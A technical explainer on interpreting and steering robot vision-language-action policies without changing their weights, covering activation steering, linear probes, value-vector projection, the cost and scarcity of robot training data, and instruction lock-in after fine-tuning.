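# Interpreting and Steering Robot Policy Models Without Additional Training

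## Robot policy models and the meaning of "without training"

A robot policy is a model that maps a robot's observations, and often a written instruction, to the robot's next actions. One leading type is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers start with a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the web. They then train it on recordings of robots at work until it outputs motor commands. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model that generates robot actions directly.

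Suppose a vision-language-action (VLA) model carries a full cup higher than its owner would like. The usual remedy is to record more demonstrations and train again. With newer methods, researchers instead read what the network computes, or change its behaviour while it runs, without changing the policy's weights. Papers often call these methods "training-free", which strictly means only that the weights stay fixed. The number of recordings, labels or attempts on a real robot needed beforehand ranges from zero to dozens or more. Following a policy through a single decision shows what each method reads or changes.

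### One control step

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that takes in two or three camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and the robot arm's current joint angles. An image encoder turns each patch of each image into a vector, and the words become vectors of the same length. These vectors form a long sequence, and researchers call each position in it a token, whether it holds a word, an image patch or a robot command.

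The sequence then passes through a transformer, which is a stack of layers (18 of them in π0). Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the vision-language part of π0 this vector has 2,048 numbers. In OpenVLA, an older open model, it has 4,096 and passes through 32 layers, according to *ROCKET* (2026). A layer makes two additions. Attention lets a position collect information from other positions, which is how the word "cup" can come to bear on the patches that show one. The feed-forward part then works on each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

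$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{other positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{FFN}(x)$$

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the feed-forward part as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a number that depends on the input, and $w_i$ is the neuron's value vector, which is fixed in the weights. More generally, an activation is any number or vector that the network computes for a particular input. Because layers only add to the stream, we can also add a vector to it, and all later layers will process the result as if the network had produced it. Activation steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing activations in this way while it runs.

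Next come the actions. π0 predicts a chunk of 50 future commands at once, and it starts from 50 vectors of random noise. A second, smaller set of weights, the action expert, processes these noisy commands together with the joint angles. Through attention it also draws on the patches and the words. Its output is a velocity, meaning a direction in which to move each noisy command. This is flow matching. In training, the developers mix a recorded chunk $A$ with noise $\epsilon$,

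$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, $A - \epsilon$. (Black and colleagues print this target as $\epsilon - A$, which has the wrong sign for the integration rule they give.) At run time $\tau$ starts at 0, where everything is noise, and the model takes ten steps:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

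where $v$ is the predicted velocity and $o$ the observation. After the tenth step the noise has become a chunk of commands.

With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, the computation takes 73 milliseconds. The robot then carries out the first part of the chunk without new camera images. Arms that run at 20 commands per second execute 16 commands in 0.8 seconds, and faster arms execute 25 in half a second. By then the hand is closer to the cup. The cameras take new pictures and the process repeats.

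### Action tokens and action experts

OpenVLA produces actions the way a language model produces sentences, without an action expert or noise. As *OpenVLA* (2024) explains, two vision encoders process the image, a small network called a projector maps their output into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and Llama 2 predicts seven numbers that specify how to move the arm and gripper. Because a language model can only pick from a vocabulary, the developers divided each number's usual range in the training data into 256 equal bins and overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with those bins. Each action is therefore a string of seven tokens. The model receives one image at a time, with no history, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes. It runs at about six steps per second. The shared vocabulary helps interpretability because the same output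 layer scores both ordinary words and robot movements.

Binning works badly for fast, dexterous movement. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, count 700 tokens for one second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 commands per second. Neighbouring tokens are nearly identical, so a model can reach a low training error by copying the last one. They
 therefore compress the movement first. They apply a cosine transform to the chunk, as JPEG does to images, round the small coefficients to zero, and merge frequent combinations into single tokens. The same second of folding then takes 53 tokens. π0-FAST is π0 with this tokenizer in place of flow matching. It takes about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk, against 100 for the flow version, but in tests on the DROID robot platform it followed instructions more closely, while the flow version often ignored them.

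Where an edit can take effect depends on the model's design. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, formalize the difference. In a model like OpenVLA, the action depends only on the last layer's output, while in a model with an action expert, it can depend on every layer of the vision-language part. In π0, the two sets of weights interact only through attention. Information flows only from the vision-language part to the action expert, because the image patches and words cannot attend to the joint angles or the noisy commands. An edit to the vision-language part can therefore affect the arm only through the action expert's attention, so an edit made there after the last attention layer has no effect.

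Two later models vary the scheme. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) takes joint readings as text tokens and first generates a subtask such as "pick up the plate". Its action expert then uses the subtask instead of the original instruction. The developers trained this model on FAST tokens first and added the action expert in a second stage. GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, passes the output embeddings of its vision-language model to a separate transformer, which also receives the robot's state and the noisy actions. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes the vision-language model as frozen, meaning that NVIDIA kept its weights fixed while training the action part. For steering, a frozen policy is one in which no weight anywhere changes during the intervention.

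### Current models and the ones researchers open up

Newer models than these exist as of late 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor from Physical Intelligence in April, and *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites another VLA from this year, Qwen-VLA. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which it calls a "world-action model". The company says it pretrained the model on more than a million hours of first-person human video.

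Limited access is probably a large part of why interpretability lags behind. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of a hosted service for the company's latest models. Customers upload their data, start fine-tuning on the company's machines and run the resulting model through a hosted gateway. Someone who receives only actions from a model cannot read or overwrite its activations. Most of the experiments therefore use OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, which outsiders can run on their own computers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, November 2026) still used OpenVLA and π0.5, along with the newer LingBot-VLA. Whether results from these models carry over to the latest ones is an open question.

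### Why a robot is not a chatbot with arms

Many steering methods come from research on language models, where each word the model generates is added unchanged to its next input. In a robot's feedback loop, which engineers call closed-loop control, the result of a command depends on motors, friction and whether a cup slips, and that result comes back as a new camera image.

If a policy's commands are small displacements and an edit makes each one a millimetre lower, a robot that carries out 16 commands between observations will end up with its hand 16 millimetres lower than it would have been. The policy may correct for this after the next observation, in which case the edit achieves less than its size suggests. Or the hand may be somewhere no demonstrator put it, and the next chunk of commands comes out worse. Ahmed and colleagues point out that policies with remarkable scores on standard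 benchmarks fail sharply when the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting position changes, and that small action errors compound over a long task even in familiar conditions. Action chunks help somewhat by making movement more consistent over time, and Pertsch and colleagues credit them with reducing compounding error. However, the robot keeps following a bad chunk until its next observation.

This also affects what an experiment can prove. When Häon and colleagues tested "slow" and "fast" steering on a real arm, they computed the steered actions at every step but executed only the unsteered ones. The comparison was clean because every variant saw the same images, but it doesn't show what the arm would have done if it had followed the steered commands throughout. In their test of how high the arm lifts a toy, each variant controlled the robot for ten rollouts (complete attempts at the task).

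### Reading, causing and steering

The inference from "the network contains this information" to "we can control the robot with it" has two gaps that are easy to miss.

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict some quantity, such as gripper height, from the activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that probes recover the position of the robot's hand in four VLAs with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect, but recover the upcoming action much less well. π0.5 receives the joint readings as input, so a position probe on that model may partly be recovering that input. Even a perfect probe does not show whether the policy uses the information.

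To show that a policy acts through an internal feature, a researcher has to change the activation, keep the input the same and see whether the action changes. A random change of the same size is a good control, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a network. Buurmeijer and colleagues shifted activations in π0 and π0-FAST along a direction a probe had found, and the average commanded vertical movement rose and fell with the size of the shift. Ahmed and colleagues fixed an internal feature at a high value only to confirm that the policy acts through it, not to control the robot.

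Steering has to produce the wanted behaviour over a whole rollout, and the robot should still finish its task. An arm that keeps the cup low but never reaches the plate satisfies the constraint and fails the task. Buurmeijer and colleagues built a controller that moves the activations just far enough to bring the probe's prediction into a target range. The mathematics guarantees this result only for the prediction, so they had to measure the robot's behaviour separately, and some rollouts still went the wrong way.

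### LIBERO and DROID

LIBERO, one of two common test settings, is a family of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects, for example picking up a black bowl and placing it on a plate. Pertsch and colleagues report averages over four of its suites: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10. LIBERO-10, also known as LIBERO-Long, has ten longer tasks with several stages. A simulator can restart exactly the same scene, so Häon and colleagues could compare steered and unsteered attempts from identical starting points. It also tracks every object's position, so labeling attempts as successes or failures takes very little work.

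DROID is both a dataset of real robot manipulation and the standard robot-arm platform its contributors used to record it. The dataset has 15 commands per second. Pertsch and colleagues trained a policy on this data and tested it on three university campuses, with tables, objects and camera angles it had never seen. Without further training, the policy could pick up and place objects, open cupboards and turn on taps, though they called it "far from perfect".

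Results in LIBERO deserve some caution, because a direction that is easy to find in simulation may be harder to find on a real robot. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that their action probes scored about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO, while their position probes scored about the same. They suggest that policies trained on LIBERO's scripted demonstrations learn a rather rigid mapping from state to action. They also note that real action data is noisier, which alone would lower the scores.

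Another advantage of a standard platform is that developers publish policies that already work on it, because many laboratories own the same hardware. Häon and colleagues used a different arm, a UR5, and π0-FAST could not reasonably perform tasks on it without fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned the policy on their own small datasets, 75 episodes for one task and 120 for the other. They deliberately varied the lifting height and speed in those recordings without labelling the variation. The later steering was "without training" in the sense that it changed no weights, but it acted on a policy that had just been trained on examples of the behaviours they wanted to bring out.

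### What each kind of method needs

A strict standard for "without training" would rule out using extra data or interacting with a real or simulated environment to find the intervention. The table sorts methods by what they need beyond a working policy.

| Requirement | What somebody has to do first | Extra data | New robot or simulator time | Meets the strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights only | Inspect the weights and choose neurons, as Häon and colleagues did | None | None | Yes |
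| Existing demonstrations | Run recorded episodes through the frozen policy and store its activations | Yes, already recorded | None | No |
| New rollouts with success labels | Let the policy attempt the task and mark each attempt as a success or a failure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled examples for a probe | Pair activations with measured or hand-labelled values, as Buurmeijer and colleagues did | Yes | Only if no existing recording has the labels | No |
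| A separately trained auxiliary model | Train a second network on the policy's activations, as Ahmed and colleagues did with a sparse autoencoder | Yes, often a lot | Only if existing recordings are too few | No |

Only the first row passes, with a qualification. Häon and colleagues chose their neurons by looking at the weights, without any robot data. But steering a neuron also requires a strength, which the weights do not supply. In their simulated speed experiment, they tried two cluster sizes and six strengths, with 100 rollouts for each configuration. They used those rollouts to measure the effect, not to choose the neurons. However, anyone who wants to slow the arm by a certain amount will have to try some values and watch the results, and the method then no longer belongs in the first row.

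A looser standard would rule out only new robot time. It would allow the use of existing demonstrations, and often of probes and auxiliary models too. This may be the standard that matters for a laboratory that already has old recordings. A single method can also need several kinds of data or training. For example, Ahmed and colleagues train their sparse autoencoder without labels, then fit a failure alarm on episodes with known outcomes.

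The same requirement can also take very different amounts of work to meet. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes for their closed-loop tests on 50 rollouts of the unsteered policy, which they needed anyway as a baseline. These rollouts took some computer time in LIBERO, while the test with a mug of coffee on the real arm required someone to put the mug back 50 times.

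## Why robot data is scarce and costly

Somebody usually has to set up a robot and record data on purpose, because a usable recording pairs what the robot's cameras saw with the commands its motors received at the same moment. Such data is rarely a by-product of other activity, unlike the emails, manuals and forum posts that people write for their own reasons and AI developers later collect.

### Making a demonstration

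The usual way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot in real time while a computer records the session. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026) describes several kinds of controls. With leader-follower arms, the operator moves one arm by hand and the robot's arm copies it joint by joint. Operators recorded DROID with virtual-reality controllers instead, and software converted their hand movements into joint commands. These controllers work with many different robots but can add delay and reduce precision.

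*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, collected 100 demonstrations of each task, using four operators so that one person's habits would not dominate. Its 1,800 demonstrations across three kinds of robot total only 17.91 hours, an average of about 36 seconds each.

When an operator controls a robot to record data, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The robots also need maintenance and someone to watch for accidents, and doubling the pace means buying more robots and hiring more operators. The resulting movements are slower and less fluid than a person's own. The robotics company Generalist attributes this to delay, poor visibility and the operator's inability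 to feel what the gripper touches.

Robot data is most useful on the robot that recorded it. Joint angles recorded on one arm will put the gripper in the wrong place on an arm with different proportions. Recording the gripper's position instead makes the data easier to share, but only if both laboratories use the same coordinate frame and control conventions. Camera placement causes a similar problem, because a policy trained on images from above the table has not been trained on images from the side.

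### How much there is

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they call the largest open teleoperation dataset. The table compares it with other collections. Most of the older figures come from Ye and colleagues, and DROID's scene count comes from *OSCAR* (2026). The last two rows cover recordings of people without robots. The source for NVIDIA's collection is O’Shei (2026), *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

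| Collection | Year | Episodes | Hours | Variety | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 2.4 million | Not reported | 527 tasks | 22 types of robot |
| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 | 350 | 86 tasks, 564 scenes | 1 type of robot |
| AgiBot World Beta | 2025 | 1 million | 2,976 | 217 tasks, five kinds of setting | 1 type of robot |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | 2025–26 | 310,000 | Over 1,000 | 739 tasks | 6 types of robot |
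| ABC-130K | 2026 | 134,806 | 3,553 | 195 tasks | 1 type of robot |
| Generalist's GEN-1 corpus | 2026 | Not reported | Over 500,000 | Millions of activities | People with wearable devices |
| NVIDIA Human-1M | 2026 | Not reported | 1 million (100,000 public) | Not reported | People with head cameras and hand tracking |

These numbers are approximate. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) credits DROID with 95,000 episodes and 500 hours, perhaps because its count includes attempts that others leave out. The Qwen developers kept only three parts of Open X-Embodiment, about 600 hours, for training. Allshire and colleagues note that the quality varies widely and that the instruction and action labels are noisy, which might explain such a choice.

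Companies and state-backed centres hold more robot data than they publish. Allshire and colleagues developed their models on an internal corpus of 7,000 hours, twice the size of the public release. The director of a Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots told Zhang (2026) that the centre had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data (*Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*).

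The number of hours in a dataset is also a poor measure of its variety. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) describes 32,518 teleoperated episodes, totaling 531.7 hours, from just four household settings. Nearly half the episodes come from a clothes-folding station.

### What an hour costs

Nobody seems to publish full accounts of what robot data costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a company in China wanted to record 3,553 hours, as much as ABC-130K contains. Data collectors there can earn as little as 120 yuan a day, according to *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 report from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体. If an eight-hour shift yields four hours of recordings, with the rest spent on resets, failed attempts and breaks, the company would need 888 shifts. Wages would come to about 107,000 yuan, or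 $15,000 at seven yuan to the dollar.

Checking and labelling footage costs far more than capturing it. In EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), an unnamed industry expert estimates that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for robot training. At that rate, preparing 3,553 hours would cost between $254,000 and $355,000. The robots are an additional expense. Allshire and colleagues price the robot used to collect AgiBot World at $30,000, so twenty would cost $600,000. Twenty robots would record the 3,553 hours in about nine weeks.

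The total is between $870,000 and $970,000, or roughly $260 per recorded hour. The four-hour yield is a guess, and the preparation price may not carry over exactly from video to teleoperation. The estimate leaves out rent, repairs and supervisors, but the company could also reuse the robots. At Chinese wages, operators account for less than 2% of the total, so cheaper labour alone would not make robot data cheap. Operators in California would cost many times more.

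### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*), estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings and took a little under a year to collect. At that rate, building a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take about 100,000 years.

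The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). At three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 119,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens, whereas ABC-130K would take 148 days to play back without a break.

Reading time is an odd unit for robot data, though, and the choice of unit changes the token count by a factor of more than 4,000. At the same reading speed, ABC-130K's 3,553 hours correspond to 68 million tokens. Counting compressed commands instead, at the 53 tokens per second that the FAST tokenizer needed for shirt folding, gives about 680 million. Counting image patches, with three cameras at 30 frames per second and 256 patches per frame, gives 295 billion.

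None of these figures measures how much a model can learn from the data. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, and the recordings in ABC-130K average 18 hours per task, so the dataset contains far less variety than 295 billion tokens of text. But a VLA starts from a model that can already recognize objects such as cups. Robot data only has to supply what web data lacks, and nobody knows how many hours of robot data that takes.

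Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually prevail, and the disagreement is about when. He recommends combining learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering", such as explicit motion planning, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and collect data on the job. He has a stake in the debate because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach. According to The Robot Report, Science Robotics published a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the debate between data and engineering.

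The bluntest reply came three months later in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), which has a section titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 it had passed half a million hours, or 57 years. The 119,000 years of text is about 2,000 times that amount, and about 1,000 times NVIDIA's million hours. Goldberg's forecast assumed that collection would continue at its 2025 pace, but by this count it was faster.

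However, Goldberg was talking about video combined with robot motion commands, and Generalist says that it pretrained its models without any robot data, so by his definition the gap has barely narrowed. That matters less if recordings of people can substitute for recordings of robots, and the company has decent evidence that they can. With about an hour of robot data per task, far less than 100,000 years, GEN-1 reached an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Models without the pretraining averaged 19%. The company chose these simple, repetitive tasks itself, and it says that others it tried did not reach such rates.

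### Ways around the shortage

Simulation produces recordings at almost no extra cost once somebody has built the scenes. It also supplies labels that are hard to get in a real room, such as the exact pose of every object. NVIDIA says that synthetic data let its researchers develop GR00T N1.5 in 36 hours, instead of the nearly three months that collecting data by hand would have taken. InternData-A1, which *OSCAR* lists as synthetic, supplied 3,701 hours to a pool of data that Ye and colleagues assembled, more than any other source.

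Simulation models contact poorly, though Goldberg grants that it works well for robots that walk or fly. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. A simulation with such errors can still look realistic.

Video of people at work is growing fastest. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, a leading first-person collection from 2021 has 3,670 hours, one from 2025 has about 100,000, and a 2026 collection that mixes first-person and third-person video has 967,000. A head-mounted camera is much easier to set up than a robot, and one person can carry it through many homes. 高 (2026) reports in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场* that Chinese recruiters already advertise this work as a part-time job people can do at home. But the footage lacks robot data such as joint torques, touch and the motor limits of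 a particular gripper, as O’Shei points out. People's hands also often hide the point of contact. According to EconoTimes, the EgoScale project reported gains from human video but still used matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further robot training.

Handheld grippers are an intermediate way to collect data. A person carries a gripper fitted with a camera, and software reconstructs the gripper's path for a robot to follow. The first such system, the Universal Manipulation Interface of 2024, came with 2,500 demonstrations, while a 2026 collection in the same survey has nearly 790,000. The devices don't record joint readings or how a robot's motors respond, and their tracking gets worse when the hand moves fast or something blocks the camera. A recorded movement also has to be tried on a robot to confirm that it works.

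Pooling datasets makes better use of existing recordings. Ye and colleagues converted parts of six dataset families into one file format and got 10,208 hours, including simulation. Their automatic checks marked 135 hours as faulty, most often because the recorded joint angles and gripper position did not match. They warn that a shared format does not make the commands interchangeable, since the same number may rotate the elbow on one robot and do something else on another. Pooling also adds no new hours, and the largest open teleoperation datasets have grown slowly recently. ABC-130K is only a fifth larger than AgiBot World Beta was a year earlier.

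The last source is robots already at work. Goldberg writes that Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data over four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is about 193,000 hours, far more than any teleoperated set in the table, but nearly all of it shows packages. Robots doing a wider range of jobs would produce more varied data, but companies can't deploy them until they do those jobs well enough.

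The data shortage changed somewhat between 2024 and late 2026. Recordings of human hands are becoming plentiful, at least for companies that can pay for them, but recordings from robots remain scarce, especially ones that include touch, failures and recoveries.

### Gaps in what activations can reveal

This cost is one reason researchers want to work on a policy's internals. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that retraining is rarely an option when a policy must become more cautious, and that its internal representations offer a cheaper way to change its behavior. But data scarcity also limits this approach, because many interpretability tools learn from activations produced from robot recordings.

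Suppose we record a policy's activations in those four household settings. The policy may well retain a concept of fire or of a wheelchair from its training on the web, but thousands of laundry demonstrations will hardly activate it. A tool fitted to these activations is likely to miss the concept, and we could easily conclude that the policy lacks it. Häon and colleagues worked from the weights partly for this reason. They thought the open robot datasets were unlikely to cover everything a VLA might retain from its earlier training, and sparse autoencoders also need large amounts of data.

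Narrow recordings can also make two concepts hard to separate. If the operators always slowed down when carrying a cup, a probe meant to detect slow movement may instead detect the cup, and the mistake would not show up in the data.

The new million-hour collections of head-camera footage showing human hands are probably less useful for interpreting and steering robot policies than their size suggests. π0 takes as input the robot's joint angles and images from its own cameras, and the footage includes neither. We could still feed the footage to the model, but its activations might be quite different from those it produces when controlling a robot.

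### Lock-in after fine-tuning on few demonstrations

Most laboratories can't collect thousands of hours of robot data, so they fine-tune a pretrained policy on a small dataset of their own. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Breaking Lock-In* that the resulting policy can stop following instructions. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task in simulation and 80 per task on a real DROID arm, then changed one part of the instruction while keeping the scene the same. A policy fine-tuned only on "stack blue block on green block" still stacked blue on green when told to do the reverse, even though it had the skill and had seen both colours before.

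Lock-in occurs when a policy sticks to what it learned in training even though the instruction asks for something else. In concept lock-in, it sticks to the object or attribute from training, such as bread when the instruction says apple. In spatial lock-in, it sticks to the location, such as the cup on the right when the instruction says left.

Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the weights of the image encoder close to their original values. At run time, the policy computes its velocity twice at each denoising step, once for the instruction it was trained on and once for the new one, and exaggerates the difference:

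$$v = v_{\text{trained}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{trained}})$$

With $w = 1$, this is the velocity for the new instruction. A larger $w$ pushes the arm further from its habit. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts with new instructions. RETAIN is an earlier method that blends the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. π0.5-DROID is a version trained on the much larger DROID dataset, and Huang and colleagues tested this version only on the real arm.

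| Change in the instruction | DeLock | Without guidance | Without the penalty | RETAIN | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the mug | 19 | 17 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Order of the blocks | 19 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Which food to pick up | 17 | 15 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Upper or lower microwave | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Left or right plate | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Left or right cup | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
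| Which labelled door to open | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, the policy nearly solves the first three tasks but failed all 80 attempts at the other four, as it did with guidance alone. It seems that guidance can amplify a distinction only if the policy still makes it, and that ordinary fine-tuning can erode that distinction. Training-free steering methods in general depend on what the last round of training left in the policy, because they don't change its weights. Häon and colleagues found a related narrowing in the weights, where fine-tuning on DROID favoured some action tokens over others.

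The comparison with RETAIN is imperfect because RETAIN updated all of the policy's weights, while DeLock trained small adapters in the language and action parts. DeLock also requires the user to know the old instruction, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on short tasks. More data did not fix every failure either. π0.5-DROID seemed to pick a side at random on the cup task, and it never opened the right door.

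A small dataset may not be the only cause of the lock-in. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 83% on ten short tasks after only ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations each. Those steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, and the model could still improvise. After being trained to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana when given one. Generalist found that such improvisation grew stronger with fewer training steps, presumably because the model stayed closer to its pretrained state. Huang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on each task, but their model also differs from Generalist's in many other ways, so we can't say how much of the lock-in came from having few demonstrations and how much from repeating them so many times.

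## Reading concepts from a policy's weights

Training a robot policy starts from weights that already encode a lot of knowledge about words and images. Value-vector projection is one way to check what remains of that knowledge after training. It turns each neuron's value vector into a ranked list of words. The method comes from research on language models, and Häon and colleagues applied it to robot policies in 2025.

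### From value vectors to words

The method starts by writing the feed-forward layer as a sum, $\sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$, in which each neuron's activation $f_i(x)$ scales its fixed value vector $w_i$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared this sum to a memory. Each neuron has a key, a vector that the layer compares with its input, and a better match gives a larger activation. They looked up the text that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as phrases that end in a time range.

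A value vector has the same length as the residual stream. At the end of the network, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix $E$, which has one row $e_t$ for each vocabulary entry $t$, to get a score for every entry. Because layers only add to the stream, we can separate out what one neuron contributes to a score:

$$e_t \cdot \big(x + f_i(x)\, w_i\big) = e_t \cdot x + f_i(x)\,(e_t \cdot w_i)$$

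Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, pointed out that $f_i(x)$ depends on the input while $e_t \cdot w_i$ depends only on the weights. Multiplying the value vector by the whole matrix gives the fixed part for every entry at once:

$$r_i = E\, w_i$$

Sorting $r_i$ in descending order ranks words by how strongly the neuron promotes them. For one neuron in GPT-2, an early language model, the list begins with "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

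The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the output. It also omits the later layers, whose outputs may depend on what the neuron adds, so the list describes only the neuron's direct effect on the output. The order holds only for positive activations. Activations in the 2020 model could not be negative, but OpenVLA and π0 compute each activation as a product of two factors, which can be negative. In that case, the neuron lowers the scores of its "top" words.

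### A toy example

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary has four entries: "slow", "fast", "cup" and an action token that moves the gripper by one millimetre. The neuron's value vector is $w = (1.5, -0.5)$. The stream is $x = (0, 1)$ before the layer and the neuron's activation is 2, so the layer adds $2w = (3, -1)$ and the stream becomes $(3, 0)$.

| Entry | Row of $E$ | Score of the value vector | Score before the layer | Score after the layer |
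|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| "fast" | (−2, 0) | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| "cup" | (0, 2) | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 mm action token | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 3 |

"Slow" ranks first in the value vector's own scores (72% as a probability, against 26% for the action token), so we would label this a "slow" neuron. The neuron also raises the action token's score by 4 points, because that token's row is partly aligned with the value vector. A "slow" neuron could affect the arm directly in this way in a policy that can output only action tokens. With an activation of −1, "fast" would gain 3 points and "slow" would lose 3.

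A real VLA has hundreds of action tokens, and its movement depends on how their scores change relative to one another. A short list of a neuron's top words doesn't show these relative changes.

### Why projection needs no robot data

Projection needs only the value vectors and the output matrix, which both come with the downloaded model. OpenVLA has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 value vectors, and projection can rank the vocabulary for each one without camera images or rollouts. It can therefore find a neuron that promotes "wheelchair" even when no robot dataset contains a wheelchair.

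The method requires a vocabulary that still contains ordinary words, and OpenVLA's action tokens replaced less than 1% of its 32,000 entries. But robot training never trains the model to produce ordinary words, so the value vectors could have drifted until the words listed for each one made no sense.

### What robot training leaves in place

Häon and colleagues compared π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it is based on. They randomly sampled ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models. Following the 2022 study, they called a vector meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They counted a pattern as semantic unless a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters. The π0 model they used was apparently π0-FAST, since its top tokens include action tokens.

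One PaliGemma vector promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". In π0, a vector in layer 15 promotes "tough" and "strength", and one in the last layer promotes Spanish given names. Other vectors in both models promote only word fragments.

Häon and colleagues describe the rates of meaningful and semantic vectors as "similar" before and after robot training, but give no percentages in the text. With 180 vectors per model and rates near one half, chance could produce a difference of about ten percentage points, so the comparison rules out a large loss of the concepts the model had before robot training but not a moderate one.

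People also find patterns in noise. In 2022, Geva and colleagues gave their annotators random vectors as a control. In GPT-2, annotators linked 37% of the top tokens of real value vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a second model, the figures were 55% and 23%. Häon and colleagues adopted the 4-of-30 rule without this control, so some of the vectors they counted as meaningful probably met the rule by chance. Semantic patterns are safer evidence, because in GPT-2 they covered 25% of the tokens for real vectors and only 4% for random ones.

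Robot training added action tokens to the lists. In both OpenVLA and π0, they made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer, with the largest share in the last. In OpenVLA, we would expect 0.8% by chance. Häon and colleagues take this to mean that the models refine their actions from the earliest layers on, without a sharp switch from understanding the task to controlling the arm.

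They also write that robot training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for predicting actions. They don't say how they decided which neurons counted as rewired, and the percentage can't be worked out from the token shares. If action tokens make up a tenth of the lists in some layer, every neuron there may promote a few of them, or a tenth of the neurons may promote only action tokens.

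### What fine-tuning on DROID changes

The same approach shows how adapting a policy to one platform changes it. Häon and colleagues counted how often each token appeared in the top-100 lists of π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID, and tested each difference for significance. Nearly all the largest increases and decreases involved action tokens. These tokens appeared about equally often in the base model, but after fine-tuning some appeared much more often than others.

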